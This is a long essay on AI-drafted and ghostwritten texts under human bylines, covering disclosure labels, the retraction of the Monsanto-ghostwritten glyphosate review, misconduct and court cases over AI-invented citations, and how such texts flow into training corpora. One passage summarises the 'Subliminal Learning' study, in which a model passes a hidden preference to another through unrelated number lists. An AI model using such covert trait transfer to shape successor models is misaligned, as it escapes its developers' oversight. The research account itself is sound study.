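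The bare label applies equally to Hausmann, who used AI to shorten his own draft, and to a person who typed one sentence and signed the result. Altay and Gilardi's participants took this kind of label to mean that AI had done everything, so it is likely to harm careful users most. Naming the task avoids much of this problem, provided the label also covers checking. *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense*, for example, has a note saying that AI drafted it and the site's editors then edited it carefully. It also lists the AI under "Author" and Abu-Fadel under "Editor". Readers can therefore judge how far to trust its account of the Nieman Lab survey and know whom to ask about it.

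The prompt is harder to fudge than a description of the task. A writer may honestly call a heavy rewrite "polishing", but a reader who sees the three lines and the 800 words can judge. Anwar, too, wants authors to publish the prompt whenever a model has generated substantive content. Readers need the prompt to find out what the author contributed, so it matters little whether they can reproduce the text. A commenter on Anwar's post had objected that nobody could, because a model gives a different answer each time. A bigger problem is that a column may come out of 40 exchanges with a chatbot, some of them private. A writer could also publish a tidier prompt than the real one. The saved conversation would be better evidence, as it was for the committee at Dartmouth.

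AI policies usually don't cover funding, because a chatbot has no client as DesignWrite did, but the expert may still have one. In the bus column, the payment from taxi owners probably matters more to a reader than the drafting does, and an economist who wrote the column without AI would have the same reason to declare the payment.

A complete label can be short. The economist could write, "A chatbot drafted this column from three lines of notes, which are linked here. I checked both statistics against their sources. The Taxi Owners' Association paid me for it." Prajod and colleagues' evidence suggests that this label would lower readers' trust somewhat, and the disclosure of payment should lower it. The most practical suggestion from the experiment is to print one line at the top and put the rest a click away, as most of the readers who preferred the short label asked.

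## Accountability: who answers for a signed text that is wrong

The transport economist's label states that a chatbot drafted the column and that the economist checked both statistics. If one of the statistics is wrong anyway, somebody has to answer for it. That requires four things, which often don't occur together. Readers must be able to identify a responsible person, and that person must be able to explain the text, be obliged to correct it, and face some penalty if the error is bad enough.

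ICMJE's rules for authors deal with the first three. Punishment is mostly up to employers, misconduct boards and courts, because a journal can do little more than withdraw a paper and refuse later submissions.

### The glyphosate review

In 2000 *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review of the weedkiller Roundup and its active ingredient, glyphosate. Its authors were Gary Williams, a pathologist at New York Medical College, and two toxicologists, Robert Kroes of the University of Utrecht and Ian Munro of the Canadian firm Cantox. They concluded that Roundup "does not pose a health risk to humans". None of them worked for Roundup's maker, Monsanto. In the acknowledgments, they thanked Monsanto scientists for contributions to the exposure assessments and for "many other discussions".

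In 2017 a lawsuit by people who blamed glyphosate for their non-Hodgkin's lymphoma made Monsanto's internal emails public. The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* quotes one from May 2000, in which Lisa Drake of Monsanto thanked seven employees for three years of work that included "writing" and "relationship building" with the outside authors. Drake planned to use the authors' review to defend Roundup and set it apart from generic rivals.

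The second important email is from 2015, when the Monsanto scientist William Heydens was planning another paper. He suggested saving money by having staff write it, while outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". He added, "Recall that is how we handled Williams Kroes & Munro, 2000."

These emails are strong evidence that Monsanto staff wrote some of the review, but weaker evidence of how much, because Heydens was recalling the arrangement 15 years later and Drake did not say who wrote what. "Edit" could mean anything from changing a few commas to the kind of revision Sandra Leiblum demanded of DesignWrite.

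Little happened to the review for the next eight years. New York Medical College looked into the matter in 2017 and found "no evidence" that Williams had broken its policy against signing ghostwritten papers, according to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025). In 2018 journals corrected three other glyphosate papers with Williams as an author because the authors had not fully disclosed their ties to Monsanto. Researchers kept citing the 2000 review.

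In July 2025 Alexander Kaurov, a researcher in New Zealand, and the Harvard historian Naomi Oreskes asked the journal to retract it. They had been studying ghostwriting and assumed others had already asked. Nobody had, which Kaurov called "frankly surprising" in an interview for AgFunderNews' *Landmark glyphosate paper retracted in random reckoning for a scientific relic*. Martin van den Berg, the editor who handled the request, finished the investigation in a month. He admitted the journal could have retracted the paper in 2017 but said nobody had brought the emails to his attention.

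Van den Berg's retraction notice appeared in November 2025 and gave several grounds:

- Monsanto employees had apparently helped to write the review, and the authors had not said so.
- Monsanto may have paid the authors, who did not disclose any payment.
- The conclusion about cancer rested solely on unpublished Monsanto studies, although at least five other long-term animal studies existed by 1999.
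- Nobody could tell which parts Monsanto's staff had written.
- Williams, the only surviving author, had not replied to the journal's questions.

He added that the retraction took no position on whether glyphosate causes cancer.

Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, denies that anyone hid the company's role and points to the acknowledgments. In them, the authors thanked Monsanto's staff for assessments, discussions and "scientific support", but Drake had thanked the staff for writing. The Study 329 paper similarly credited Sally Laden with "editorial assistance", though critics believe she did more.

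The byline identified three people, but this was of little use to the journal by 2025 because Kroes had died in 2006 and Munro in 2011. Nobody explained the text, an editor who had nothing to do with the original paper made the correction, and nobody on the byline was formally penalized.

### What the retraction says about glyphosate

In a July 2026 editorial, *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues called for the journal to reinstate the review. Most of the 66 signatories are toxicologists. They mainly object that van den Berg identified no scientific flaw or fraud, only doubts about procedure. The omitted animal studies belonged to other companies, so Monsanto could not have shared them, and the authors had told readers about the gap. Later reviewers who did see those studies also found no evidence that glyphosate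 causes cancer. The European Food Safety Authority said in 2017 that ghostwriting would not have changed its assessment. Borgert and colleagues argue that if editors had doubts, they should have invited a refereed rebuttal instead of retracting a paper whose authors were mostly dead.

They have a good answer on the omitted studies, but their case for independent confirmation is more mixed. One of the papers they rely on is a 2015 review by Helmut Greim, who also signed the editorial, and three co-authors, including David Saltmiras, who disclosed that he worked for Monsanto. Another, from 2016, had to be corrected over its disclosures. Better support comes from regulators who examined the underlying studies themselves, including the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The World Health Organization's cancer agency nevertheless classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans"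 in 2015. They disagree partly because the cancer agency judges whether a substance can cause cancer, while regulators estimate the risk at the doses people are exposed to.

The likelihood ratio helps to separate the dispute over authorship from the dispute over whether glyphosate is safe. Suppose a reader in 2000 thought glyphosate was equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that a favourable review by three independent toxicologists was four times as likely if it was safe, a ratio of 4. The review would raise the reader's belief in its safety from 0.50 to 0.80. If the reader then learned that Monsanto had written the review, and would have published a favourable one either way, the ratio would fall to 1 and the belief would return to 0.50. It should not fall much further, since a company has reason to hide its role in a true paper as well as a false one.

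So the retraction removes a reason to think glyphosate is safe, without giving a reason to think it is dangerous. Regulators who have read the original studies should barely change their minds. An EPA spokesman told The New Lede that the agency had "never relied on this specific article" in its conclusions, although the agency has cited it.

Borgert and colleagues go too far in concluding that the paper should therefore have stayed published. A review contains no new data, only its authors' judgement in selecting and weighing other people's studies. If readers have been misled about who exercised that judgement, the review is defective as evidence even if every sentence in it is accurate. Van den Berg has refused to reverse the decision.

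The editorial's 66 signatories disclosed that AI had helped them search for articles, assembled their own summaries "into an initial rough draft" and checked the grammar. That disclosure is better than most because it names the tasks, and it shows that the ideas came from at least some of the signatories. But 66 signatures on a shared draft are not 66 independent assessments, and readers cannot tell how many signatories checked it. Ten declared employment, consulting or legal work connected with glyphosate interests.

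By June 2026 the publisher Taylor & Francis was investigating two more papers, Greim's review and a 2013 paper by Larry Kier and David Kirkland. Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026) quotes Kirkland as saying that the 2013 paper "was not ghostwritten" and that he had made a point of ignoring manufacturers' suggestions. Bayer called the allegations "absurd". In the 2015 email, Heydens had mentioned Greim, Kier and Kirkland as possible signers of a further paper, so the email does not show that Monsanto wrote the two papers under investigation. Taylor & Francis says it has received new information but has not described it.

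### What happened to guest authors in medicine

Universities and journals have rarely punished guest authors, even after companies' files became public. In 2012 the University of Pennsylvania cleared two psychiatrists whom a colleague had accused of signing a ghostwritten paper on paroxetine for bipolar depression. Barbara Sherwin, a McGill University psychologist who had signed one of DesignWrite's articles, said in 2009 that she had made an error by not making clear that others had contributed. Jeffrey Lacasse and Jonathan Leo checked the published policies of 50 leading American academic medical centres in 2010 and found that only about a quarter prohibited ghostwriting, so the rest had no written rule against it to enforce.

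Simon Stern and Trudo Lemmens, law professors at the University of Toronto, argued in *PLoS Medicine* in 2011 that courts should treat guest authorship as fraud, even when the paper is accurate, because a guest author claims credit for somebody else's work. They suggested that readers could bring class actions under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), an American law against organized crime that lets private plaintiffs recover three times their losses. They also argued that a company commits fraud on the court when it relies on its own ghostwritten papers in a trial, because judges and juries give weight to the supposed independence of peer-reviewed work.

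The proposal is attractive because plaintiffs would not have to prove a paper wrong, which took independent researchers years in the case of Study 329. But RICO plaintiffs must show that the fraud harmed their business or property. A doctor who read a ghostwritten review usually lost nothing measurable, and a patient would have to trace a financial loss to one article the doctor had read. George Murgatroyd's lawsuit over Study 329 failed on a related problem, because the judge was not persuaded that a journal article was a consumer good.

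Fraud also requires intent, and a guest author who meets the journals' criteria through Matheson's triple lock may sincerely believe that the byline is accurate. The law would then apply only to the crudest cases, such as a professor who signed a finished draft without changing it. The signer is also often not the one with the most to gain. Wyeth, for example, had far more at stake in its hormone papers than the academics who signed them.

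### Why a model cannot take the blame

A few researchers listed ChatGPT as a co-author soon after its release in late 2022, and journals quickly banned the practice. ICMJE's reason is that a chatbot cannot take responsibility for the work. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, also pointed out in 2023 that a tool cannot declare a conflict of interest or hold a copyright.

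A chatbot could do some of what an accountable author does. Its name and version identify it, at least until its maker retires that version. It can also explain a paragraph in the bus column when asked, perhaps better than the economist could. But in a new conversation it normally has no record of drafting the column, so it works out a new explanation from the text and can't report how the claim got there. It also has no duty to correct a published column and loses nothing if the column is wrong.

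The signer also cannot pass the blame on to the AI. Air Canada similarly suggested that its website's chatbot was responsible for its own actions after it misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay.

### Misconduct boards and invented references

Language models sometimes cite works that do not exist. The share of articles by scientists in the Netherlands with at least one such citation has risen sevenfold since ChatGPT appeared, according to Cursor's *Growing number of phantom citations in scientific articles* (2026). These errors have led to the first AI cases before misconduct boards and courts, with varied results.

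| Case | What was wrong | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Research application, Denmark, February 2025 | AI-invented references | Fabrication, but not misconduct |
| Hans Bonde's manuscript, Denmark, May 2025 | Ten invented passages and references | Misconduct |
| Virginia Dignum's book, Sweden, September 2026 | Six references to apparently nonexistent sources | Case dismissed |
| Professor's expert opinion, Sweden | A list of mostly invented articles | Not research, so not examined |
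| Student's thesis, Netherlands | Three garbled references | Not fraud |

Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, published *The AI Paradox*, a book for general readers about controlling the technology, in February 2026. A complaint to Sweden's national board for research misconduct listed six references that led nowhere and alleged that AI had written parts of the text. According to PCh24.pl's *Szwecja ma swoją Mróz-Gorgoń* (2026), she told the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* that the references were real but that LaTeX, the software she used to manage them, had garbled them in conversion. She said that her first language is Portuguese and that she had used ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to polish her English, changing perhaps a few sentences in each chapter and at most 10% of the text, but had not let AI create any of it.

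The board dismissed the case in September. Dignum called the faults "ordinary editing mistakes", according to Retraction Watch's *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use in recent book* (2026). Swedish law counts fabrication as misconduct only if it is intentional or grossly negligent, so even a dismissal on the facts would not rule out careless errors. Dignum was identifiable, gave an account of the text and faced an investigation. Readers could check her account against the complaint by looking for real works that resemble the six references.

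In a Dutch case, a student accused of fraud said that ChatGPT had made a mess of the bibliography. Cursor's *AI use in a thesis is not always fraud, highest court rules* reports that a simple search found a relevant source by the named author, from the right year, for each of the three disputed references, which made the explanation plausible. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, held that such a mistake might justify a lower grade but not a punishment for fraud.

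The two Danish decisions matter more for ghostwriting. University Post's *When does an AI error become research misconduct?* explains that the Danish board looks for intent or gross negligence as well as fabrication. In the February case, the board noted in the researchers' favour that they had not written the sections with the false references and had followed their institution's procedure for reviewing the application. In May, the board found against Bonde, a former professor at the University of Copenhagen, citing among other things his long experience and the number of invented references. One was attributed to a "John Doe". Bonde had withdrawn the manuscript after the journal's editor spotted the errors. He disputes the ruling and has asked the board to reopen the case, arguing in part that background references are not research data.

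It is reasonable to be more lenient with a researcher who trusted a colleague's section. But if trusting a chatbot's text were also an excuse, signers would face less blame the less they had written. Thomas Riis, a law professor at Copenhagen, rejects that excuse. He says researchers must look up the source of a reference whether it comes from a colleague or from AI.

The Swedish expert opinion had the most direct consequences for another person. Education researcher Martin Karlberg had applied to Uppsala University for a docentship, a senior academic qualification. A professor at Lund University submitted a signed assessment of his work that overstated how many articles he had published. Universitetsläraren's *Expert opinion was partly AI-generated* (2026) reports that nine of the ten articles listed in the assessment were wrong. The professor said they had been comparing AI's work with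 their own and had attached the wrong appendix, and that this appendix played no part in the assessment. They withdrew the opinion and gave up the fee.

The misconduct board would not take the case because an expert opinion is not research. Lund University also declined to investigate, and a department head said the appendix might as well have been a picture of a cat, according to Flamman's *Regeringens utredare lät AI-tjänst fabricera utlåtande*. In September 2026 the government chose the same professor to redesign the teaching of Swedish in schools. Karlberg had found the errors only because the assessment was about him. The dean at Uppsala said the faculty would not have noticed them, because it cannot check everything itself and so relies on outside experts. A second Swedish case, at Linköping University, came to light partly because an applicant for a history chair also found false information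 about themselves in an expert's report (Universitetsläraren's *Another case of AI in expert opinion*).

A senior author is sometimes held accountable for a junior colleague's mistake. At the University of Hong Kong, Yip Siu-fai gave up his administrative posts in 2025 after AI-invented references turned up in a paper on fertility rates for which he was corresponding author. OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Citations Lead to Academic Misconduct at University of Hong Kong* (2025) reports that the doctoral student involved also faced disciplinary action.

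### Reports from firms and governments

Policy reports often have no individual author. In 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund part of the A$440,000 that the Australian government had paid it for a report on the welfare system. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, had found references to nonexistent works and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte disclosed in a corrected version that it had used a language model, and the government said that the recommendations still stood. If the recommendations could stand without those references, they were probably not based on them.

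The same year, the news site NOTUS found that a report on children's health from the Trump administration's Make America Healthy Again commission cited studies that did not exist. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes said she had not written a paper that the report attributed to her. The White House blamed formatting problems and replaced the file with a corrected version within days, but nobody explained who had put the false references in.

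*Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five cases of AI-generated text or citations in official documents. The consulting firm KPMG published a report on AI that turned out to contain AI-fabricated material (Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of*). In Poland, PCh24.pl reports, the official in charge of promoting the country abroad received 200,000 złoty of public money for an error-filled report written largely by AI, though in that case the public at least knew whom to ask about it.

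Careful editing does not reliably catch these errors, because editors work on improving the sentences in front of them and an invented quotation usually reads well. Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth* went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes, but it still contained 26 quotations that failed later scrutiny, as he told readers in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* (Rosenbaum, 2026).

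### Expert witnesses

Courts require more of an expert than journals or newspapers do. In American federal courts, an expert who submits a written declaration signs it under penalty of perjury. The judge must be satisfied that the expert is qualified and that the opinion comes from reliable methods properly applied. Before trial, a hired expert must normally hand over a signed report that states the basis for each opinion, the data considered and the expert's fee. The other side's lawyers can then question the expert under oath.

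Some courts have also refused to accept signing as a substitute for doing the work. In *Manning v. Crockett* (1999), a federal court in Illinois held that lawyers may help an expert write a report but may not prepare the opinion from scratch and ask the expert to adopt it. A chatbot, unlike a lawyer, has no client to please, but an expert who signs an opinion it wrote has still not prepared that opinion.

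The best-known AI case is *Kohls v. Ellison*, a challenge to a Minnesota law against election deepfakes. The state submitted a declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception and technology. The declaration cited two articles that do not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third. Hancock explained that he had used GPT-4o while drafting, and that it had apparently generated citations in response to notes he had left himself to add them. He stood by his conclusions and offered a corrected version.

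In January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino excluded the declaration and refused the correction. She found Hancock's explanation plausible but wrote that citing fake sources "shatters his credibility with this Court". She also suggested that lawyers may now have to ask their witnesses whether they used AI and how they checked the results. Like van den Berg, she did not find that the expert's conclusions were false. The declaration had asked the court to rely on Hancock's word, and she decided it no longer could.

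Witnesses can lose testimony because of other people's mistakes. In a copyright case that music publishers brought against Anthropic, the company's lawyers used its chatbot, Claude, to format a reference in a declaration by Olivia Chen, an Anthropic data scientist. The cited article was real, but Claude gave it the wrong title and authors, and the lawyers missed the error. In May 2025 the judge struck the affected paragraph of Chen's testimony.

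An expert with credentials can testify under oath and still be unable to explain a figure checked with AI. In *Matter of Weber*, a 2024 New York trust dispute, a financial expert had used Microsoft's Copilot to check damages calculations. On the witness stand, the expert could not remember the prompt or say what sources Copilot had used. The judge tried a similar question on three computers and got three slightly different answers.

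Since 2010, federal rules have generally protected drafts of an expert's report from disclosure to the other side, and an expert could argue that a chatbot's drafts are protected too. Opposing lawyers can ask about the drafting, but they may not get to read the expert's conversation with the chatbot.

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would not change this. It would require machine output offered without an expert to meet the standard for expert testimony, if the same output from a person would have to meet it. The rule is meant to stop lawyers from avoiding scrutiny by leaving out the expert. An expert who adopts a model's analysis is already subject to the existing rule, so the judge has to ask whether the expert did more than sign it. The committee responsible for the evidence rules backed publishing the draft in 2025, over the Justice Department's opposition, and public comment closed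 in February 2026. Even if it receives every later approval, the rule could not take effect before December 2027.

### Punishment without explanation

AI drafting does not make a signer harder to identify, and in one respect it makes accountability simpler than medical ghostwriting did, because no hidden company writer shares the blame. Correction still depends on the institution. Newspapers and consultancies can fix an online text in an afternoon, while the journal that published the glyphosate review took 25 years.

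Punishment has become easier, at least for one kind of error. Exposing ghostwriting by DesignWrite and Monsanto took lawsuits, but anyone with a search engine can expose an invented reference. This also skews punishment toward errors that are easy to find. A misconduct board is unlikely to punish an expert who lets a model choose the argument and then checks that every reference exists. As models invent fewer references, more of the experts who sign work they did not do will be unlikely to face punishment.

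AI drafting puts the ability to explain a text at risk. A ghostwritten paper had a writer who knew why a sentence was there, and lawyers could eventually find that person's emails. When an expert signs a chatbot's column without working through it, there may be nobody who knows why it says what it does. The expert can lose a post, a fee or a judge's trust over the text and still be unable to explain its claims.

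## Provenance: bylined text in the training data of future models

Two of the three scientists who signed the glyphosate review had died by 2011, but others kept citing it for another 14 years. Some of the texts that cite it are now training data for language models. To judge such a text after the people behind it have died, a reader needs its provenance, the record of where it came from and how it was made.

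### The afterlife of the glyphosate review

Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes, who asked for the retraction, traced the review's spread through research papers, government documents and Wikipedia in *The afterlife of a ghost-written paper* (2025). According to *Is Wikipedia a merchant of (non-)doubt for glyphosate?* (e_mln_e and Bayer, 2025), Kaurov and Oreskes searched Overton, a database that records which studies policy documents cite, and went through the revision histories of Wikipedia articles. Kaurov told AgFunderNews that they had used AI to process the material because nobody could read all of it.

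The review was among the 0.1% most cited papers on glyphosate. Retraction Watch reports 614 citations in Web of Science, while a New Zealand toxicologist quoted in Science Media Centre's *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years* gives 1,311, presumably from a broader database. Most citations came without a warning. Nobody could have given one before the Monsanto emails became public in 2017, so the later citations are more revealing. For example, Health New Zealand's 2024 guidelines for public health officers cited the review as support for glyphosate's low acute toxicity.

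Some readers relied on the signers' credentials, as a ghostwriter's client would hope. In 2011 the Canadian Forest Service cited the review to answer a question about whether glyphosate causes cancer, and added that reviews by "highly qualified professional toxicologists" were the most credible sources, as Kaurov and Oreskes recount in Undark's *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate* (2025). Documents from the International Court of Justice and the European Parliament's research service also cited the review, according to Jacob (2025) in *Ghostwriters, polo shirts, and the fall of a landmark pesticide study*.

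Citations overstate how many decisions depended on the review. The European expert report that preceded glyphosate's reauthorization in 2017 cites it about 40 times, according to a *Le Monde* count repeated in *Journal finally retracts Roundup cancer study reliant on Monsanto research and ghostwriting* (Corbett, 2025). But the European Food Safety Authority said its experts had relied mainly on the original studies and their raw data.

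On 1 December 2024 three English Wikipedia articles cited the review. Several editors had tried to remove it or add a note about the ghostwriting, but others had usually undone the changes. Those who kept it said that, under Wikipedia's rules for medical sources, only published criticism of the paper's methods or findings would justify removing it. They also argued that court documents could be quoted selectively. Kaurov and Oreskes found this idea of neutrality troubling. e_mln_e and Bayer reply that the same rules keep unfounded health scares out of the encyclopedia. The rules probably do more good than harm, but they depend on journals to correct themselves, and in this case no one asked the journal to do so for eight years.

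Citations of the review on Wikipedia have declined since its retraction, though AgFunderNews still found a copy without a retraction notice on a US National Institutes of Health website. Kaurov worries that models trained on Wikipedia inherit its mistakes and that nobody knows how long the models take to catch up with corrections. The review's effect on what chatbots say about glyphosate would be hard to isolate, because models also learn from the reports of regulators who reached a similar conclusion. Deleting the review from a training corpus would leave in place the hundreds of papers that repeat its conclusion.

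### From web page to training corpus

Suppose a local newspaper publishes a column on bus fares under the transport economist's byline, with a date and a note that AI drafted it from three lines. Some weeks later, the newspaper corrects one of the column's statistics.

The makers of leading models do not publish their full recipes for training data, but Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, published its recipe for FineWeb, an English corpus of about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Guilherme Penedo and colleagues described it in 2024. Their process has five steps that matter here:

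1. **Crawl.** Common Crawl, a nonprofit, regularly visits billions of web pages and saves them with their addresses and the date of each visit. The economist's byline, date and AI note are all in the saved page. The correction is there only if the crawler returns. Many newspapers block the crawler, in which case the column may reach a corpus through a repost or a licensing deal. Amazon, for example, agreed in 2025 to pay *The New York Times* for articles that it can use to train models.
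2. **Text extraction.** A program strips out menus, advertisements and page code and tries to keep the article. Bylines, dates and notes often sit in separate boxes, so the program may drop them. FineWeb keeps the address and the date of the crawl but has no field for the author.
3. **Filtering.** Simple rules remove spam, lists of keywords and pages in other languages. For a smaller version, FineWeb-Edu, the team had a language model score pages for educational value and trained a classifier to imitate the scores. Neither version checks who wrote a page.
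4. **Removing duplicates.** A program looks for pages that share most of their wording and keeps one.
5. **Mixing.** Developers combine web pages with books, code, encyclopedias and other sources, and choose how often the model sees each.

| Step | Byline | Publication date | AI note | Later correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crawl | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept only if the crawler returns |
| Text extraction | Often lost | Often lost, though the crawl date remains | Often lost | Kept only if it is in the article's text |
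| Filtering | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |
| Removing duplicates | Depends on which copy stays | Depends on which copy stays | Depends on which copy stays | The uncorrected copy may be the one that stays |
| Mixing | Rarely attached | Rarely attached | Rarely attached | Rarely attached |

The fourth step deals with copies but not with shared drafts. Let *s* be the number of five-word sequences that two pages have in common, divided by the number that appear in either. With FineWeb's settings, the probability that the program treats the pages as duplicates is

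1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴.

If another newspaper reprints the bus column with small changes, *s* might be 0.85, and the program will catch the copy 99% of the time. If five economists ask chatbots for a column making the same argument, the drafts will share few exact sequences. Even at *s* = 0.3, the program would match two of them only about 0.1% of the time, so all five would almost certainly stay in the corpus. FineWeb removes duplicates only within each crawl, so the corrected and uncorrected versions of one column can both end up in the corpus.

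In the fifth step, a few sources can gain a great deal of weight. OpenAI reported in 2020 that GPT-3's training used each Wikipedia article 3.4 times on average, and each page from its filtered web crawl 0.44 times. A sentence on Wikipedia was therefore used nearly eight times as often as the same sentence on an ordinary page. If current developers do anything similar, three Wikipedia articles citing the glyphosate review may matter more than many more obscure web pages.

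### What models make of retracted papers

A journal's retraction notice is normally a separate document from the paper, so a model can learn from the paper without seeing the notice. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open-weight models without internet access the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted articles. The models wrongly answered that 82% to 88% of these articles had not been retracted, and when they answered correctly, their reasons were often wrong. They also wrongly identified fewer than two in a thousand of 34,070 unretracted articles as retracted. The models seem to answer "no" to nearly everything, which is a sensible guess when retractions are rare but useless for identifying retracted articles.

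A model can fail to identify a retraction without endorsing the paper's claims. Thelwall and colleagues came closer to measuring endorsement in 2025, when they asked ChatGPT ten times whether each of 61 claims from retracted or otherwise doubtful articles was true. About two-thirds of the answers were positive. Some of the claims may have been true, since editors also retract papers for reasons such as undisclosed authorship, as with the glyphosate review.

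Models that search the web can do better at avoiding retracted papers, but only if the search tool has data on retractions. In 2025 Weikuan Gu and colleagues asked ChatGPT questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Its answers cited retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in three. *MIT Technology Review* then asked several AI research tools questions based on the same papers. One of them, Consensus, cited 18 of the 21 without mentioning the retractions. After the company added retraction data to its search engine, it cited five in a repeat test.

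### What a false human byline might do

Sometimes the person on the byline does not exist. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked models from three companies to make up experts and found that each had favourite names. One version of Claude chose "Elena Vasquez" in about two-thirds of 30 answers. The researchers then searched for these names online and found them on clinic staff pages, in customer testimonials and on scientific papers.

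Brzozowski and Chung found the largest collection on Zenodo, a research repository run by the physics laboratory CERN. A search for two journals that do not exist turned up 1,655 papers, 77 of which listed Elena Vasquez, the most frequent author. The uploaders had entered publication dates from 2020 to 2023, but timestamps from the organization that registers the papers' permanent identifiers show that nearly all of them went online in March and April 2026. The identifiers are real, so scholarly databases can collect the papers automatically. Brzozowski and Chung do not show that anyone has trained a model on the papers.

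AI-drafted text is harder to detect under a real expert's name than under an invented one. Such text could affect future models in three ways, and the evidence for each is incomplete.

A human byline could help AI text get into a corpus that is supposed to contain only human writing. It makes no difference in FineWeb, whose filters ignore bylines. The risk is greater if a developer licenses a newspaper's archive and assumes that people wrote all of it because the newspaper bans AI drafting. Russell and colleagues found AI text on the opinion pages of national newspapers, but the idea that developers treat such archives as human-written without checking further is conjecture.

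Several bylines could also make one model's argument look like agreement among experts. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models answer a factual question more accurately when more documents in their training data mention both the subject of the question and the answer. Repetition makes a claim easier to learn, but five columns built on a shared draft may provide little more evidence than one. A model might be more likely to treat the claim as true if the five copies carried experts' names than if they were anonymous, but that is also conjecture.

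Finally, later models could learn an earlier model's wording and opinions from text under human bylines. Models' wording has certainly spread into published work. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues (2025) used sudden jumps in the frequency of words such as "delves" to estimate that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. Models can also shift the opinions in text they revise, as they did with student essays in a study by Abdulhai and colleagues.

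In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pick up another model's preferences even from text unrelated to them. They instructed one model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers named owls as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect generally disappeared when the two models were built from different base models. The second model also trained only on the first one's output, whereas a web corpus mixes text from many sources.

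Nobody has traced an opinion from a model into signed columns and then into the next model. In the bus column, the recommendation to run a bus every ten minutes came from the chatbot. A later model may learn that a transport economist recommended it, and a user who asks what economists think could then get the first chatbot's suggestion under a human name.

### Whether models learn more from trusted sources

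If a model treats every document alike, a respected byline does no special harm. There is some evidence that models can learn which sources to trust, though it concerns tags and web addresses rather than bylines.

Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They gave famous people made-up names and trained a model on statements saying who each name stood for. Every statement began with one of two random strings of characters. Only the statements with the first string agreed with the questions and answers that the model also trained on, so they were useful for predicting the answers. The researchers then trained the model on new statements, some with each string, but no questions about them. The model later answered more accurately about the people whose statements had the first string. It had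 learned to absorb more from text with the string that marked useful statements, even though nobody had told it what the string meant. The effect was stronger in larger models.

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024) found a related effect using invented biographies. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, the amount of useful knowledge a model could store fell to as little as a twentieth. Putting a source name such as "wikipedia.org" at the start of each useful document recovered much of the loss, even though no label marked which sources were good. Tianyu Gao and colleagues (2025) tried the idea on real web text by adding each page's address during most of training. A model with 1.6 billion parameters matched one trained without the addresses while using a third less text.

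These results apply to signed columns only indirectly. The strings in the first experiment were perfectly reliable and appeared on every statement. Text extraction often removes bylines, and few experts publish enough for a model to learn much about their reliability. A newspaper's web address is a likelier cue because it appears on thousands of pages. If a developer attached web addresses to the training text and the newspaper was mostly accurate, a model could give an unchecked AI-drafted column more weight because of the articles published alongside it. Readers similarly trusted DesignWrite's reviews because of the journals that printed them.

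Models may also ignore cues that people care about. Alexander Wan and colleagues (2024) showed models web pages that gave conflicting answers to a question. How closely a page matched the question mattered most, while scientific references and a neutral tone made little difference. The models read these pages while answering, and they may weigh sources differently during training.

### Model collapse and how much of the web is AI-written

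In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published a well-known warning about AI text in training data, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, in *Nature*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new version on text produced by the previous one. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

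Rare arguments are the first to disappear from training data. Suppose one column in 1,000 opposes free buses because of their effect on cycling. A sample of 1,000 columns has a 37% chance of containing no such column (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). If the next model is trained only on that sample, neither it nor its successors will be trained on the argument.

The experiment replaced all earlier text with the latest model's output, which no developer would do. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) instead kept the original human data and added each generation's output to it. They worked out the consequences for linear regression, a standard way of estimating how one quantity depends on others. If the first model's error is *E* and each generation produces as much data as the last, then the error after *n* generations is

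- *nE* if new data replace the old, and
- at most *E*(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²) if the data accumulate.

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten generations, the error is ten times the original in the first case and at most 1.55 times the original in the second. Experiments with language models and image generators showed the same contrast.

Later work complicates this reply but does not restore the original warning. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues (2025) showed, also for a regression problem, that when a fixed share of the data is synthetic, even 1%, adding more data eventually stops improving the model. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025), Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions of "model collapse" and argued that the worst predictions depend on unrealistic assumptions, such as discarding old data. Developers now deliberately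 train on synthetic text, usually after selecting it carefully, and models have improved greatly since 2024.

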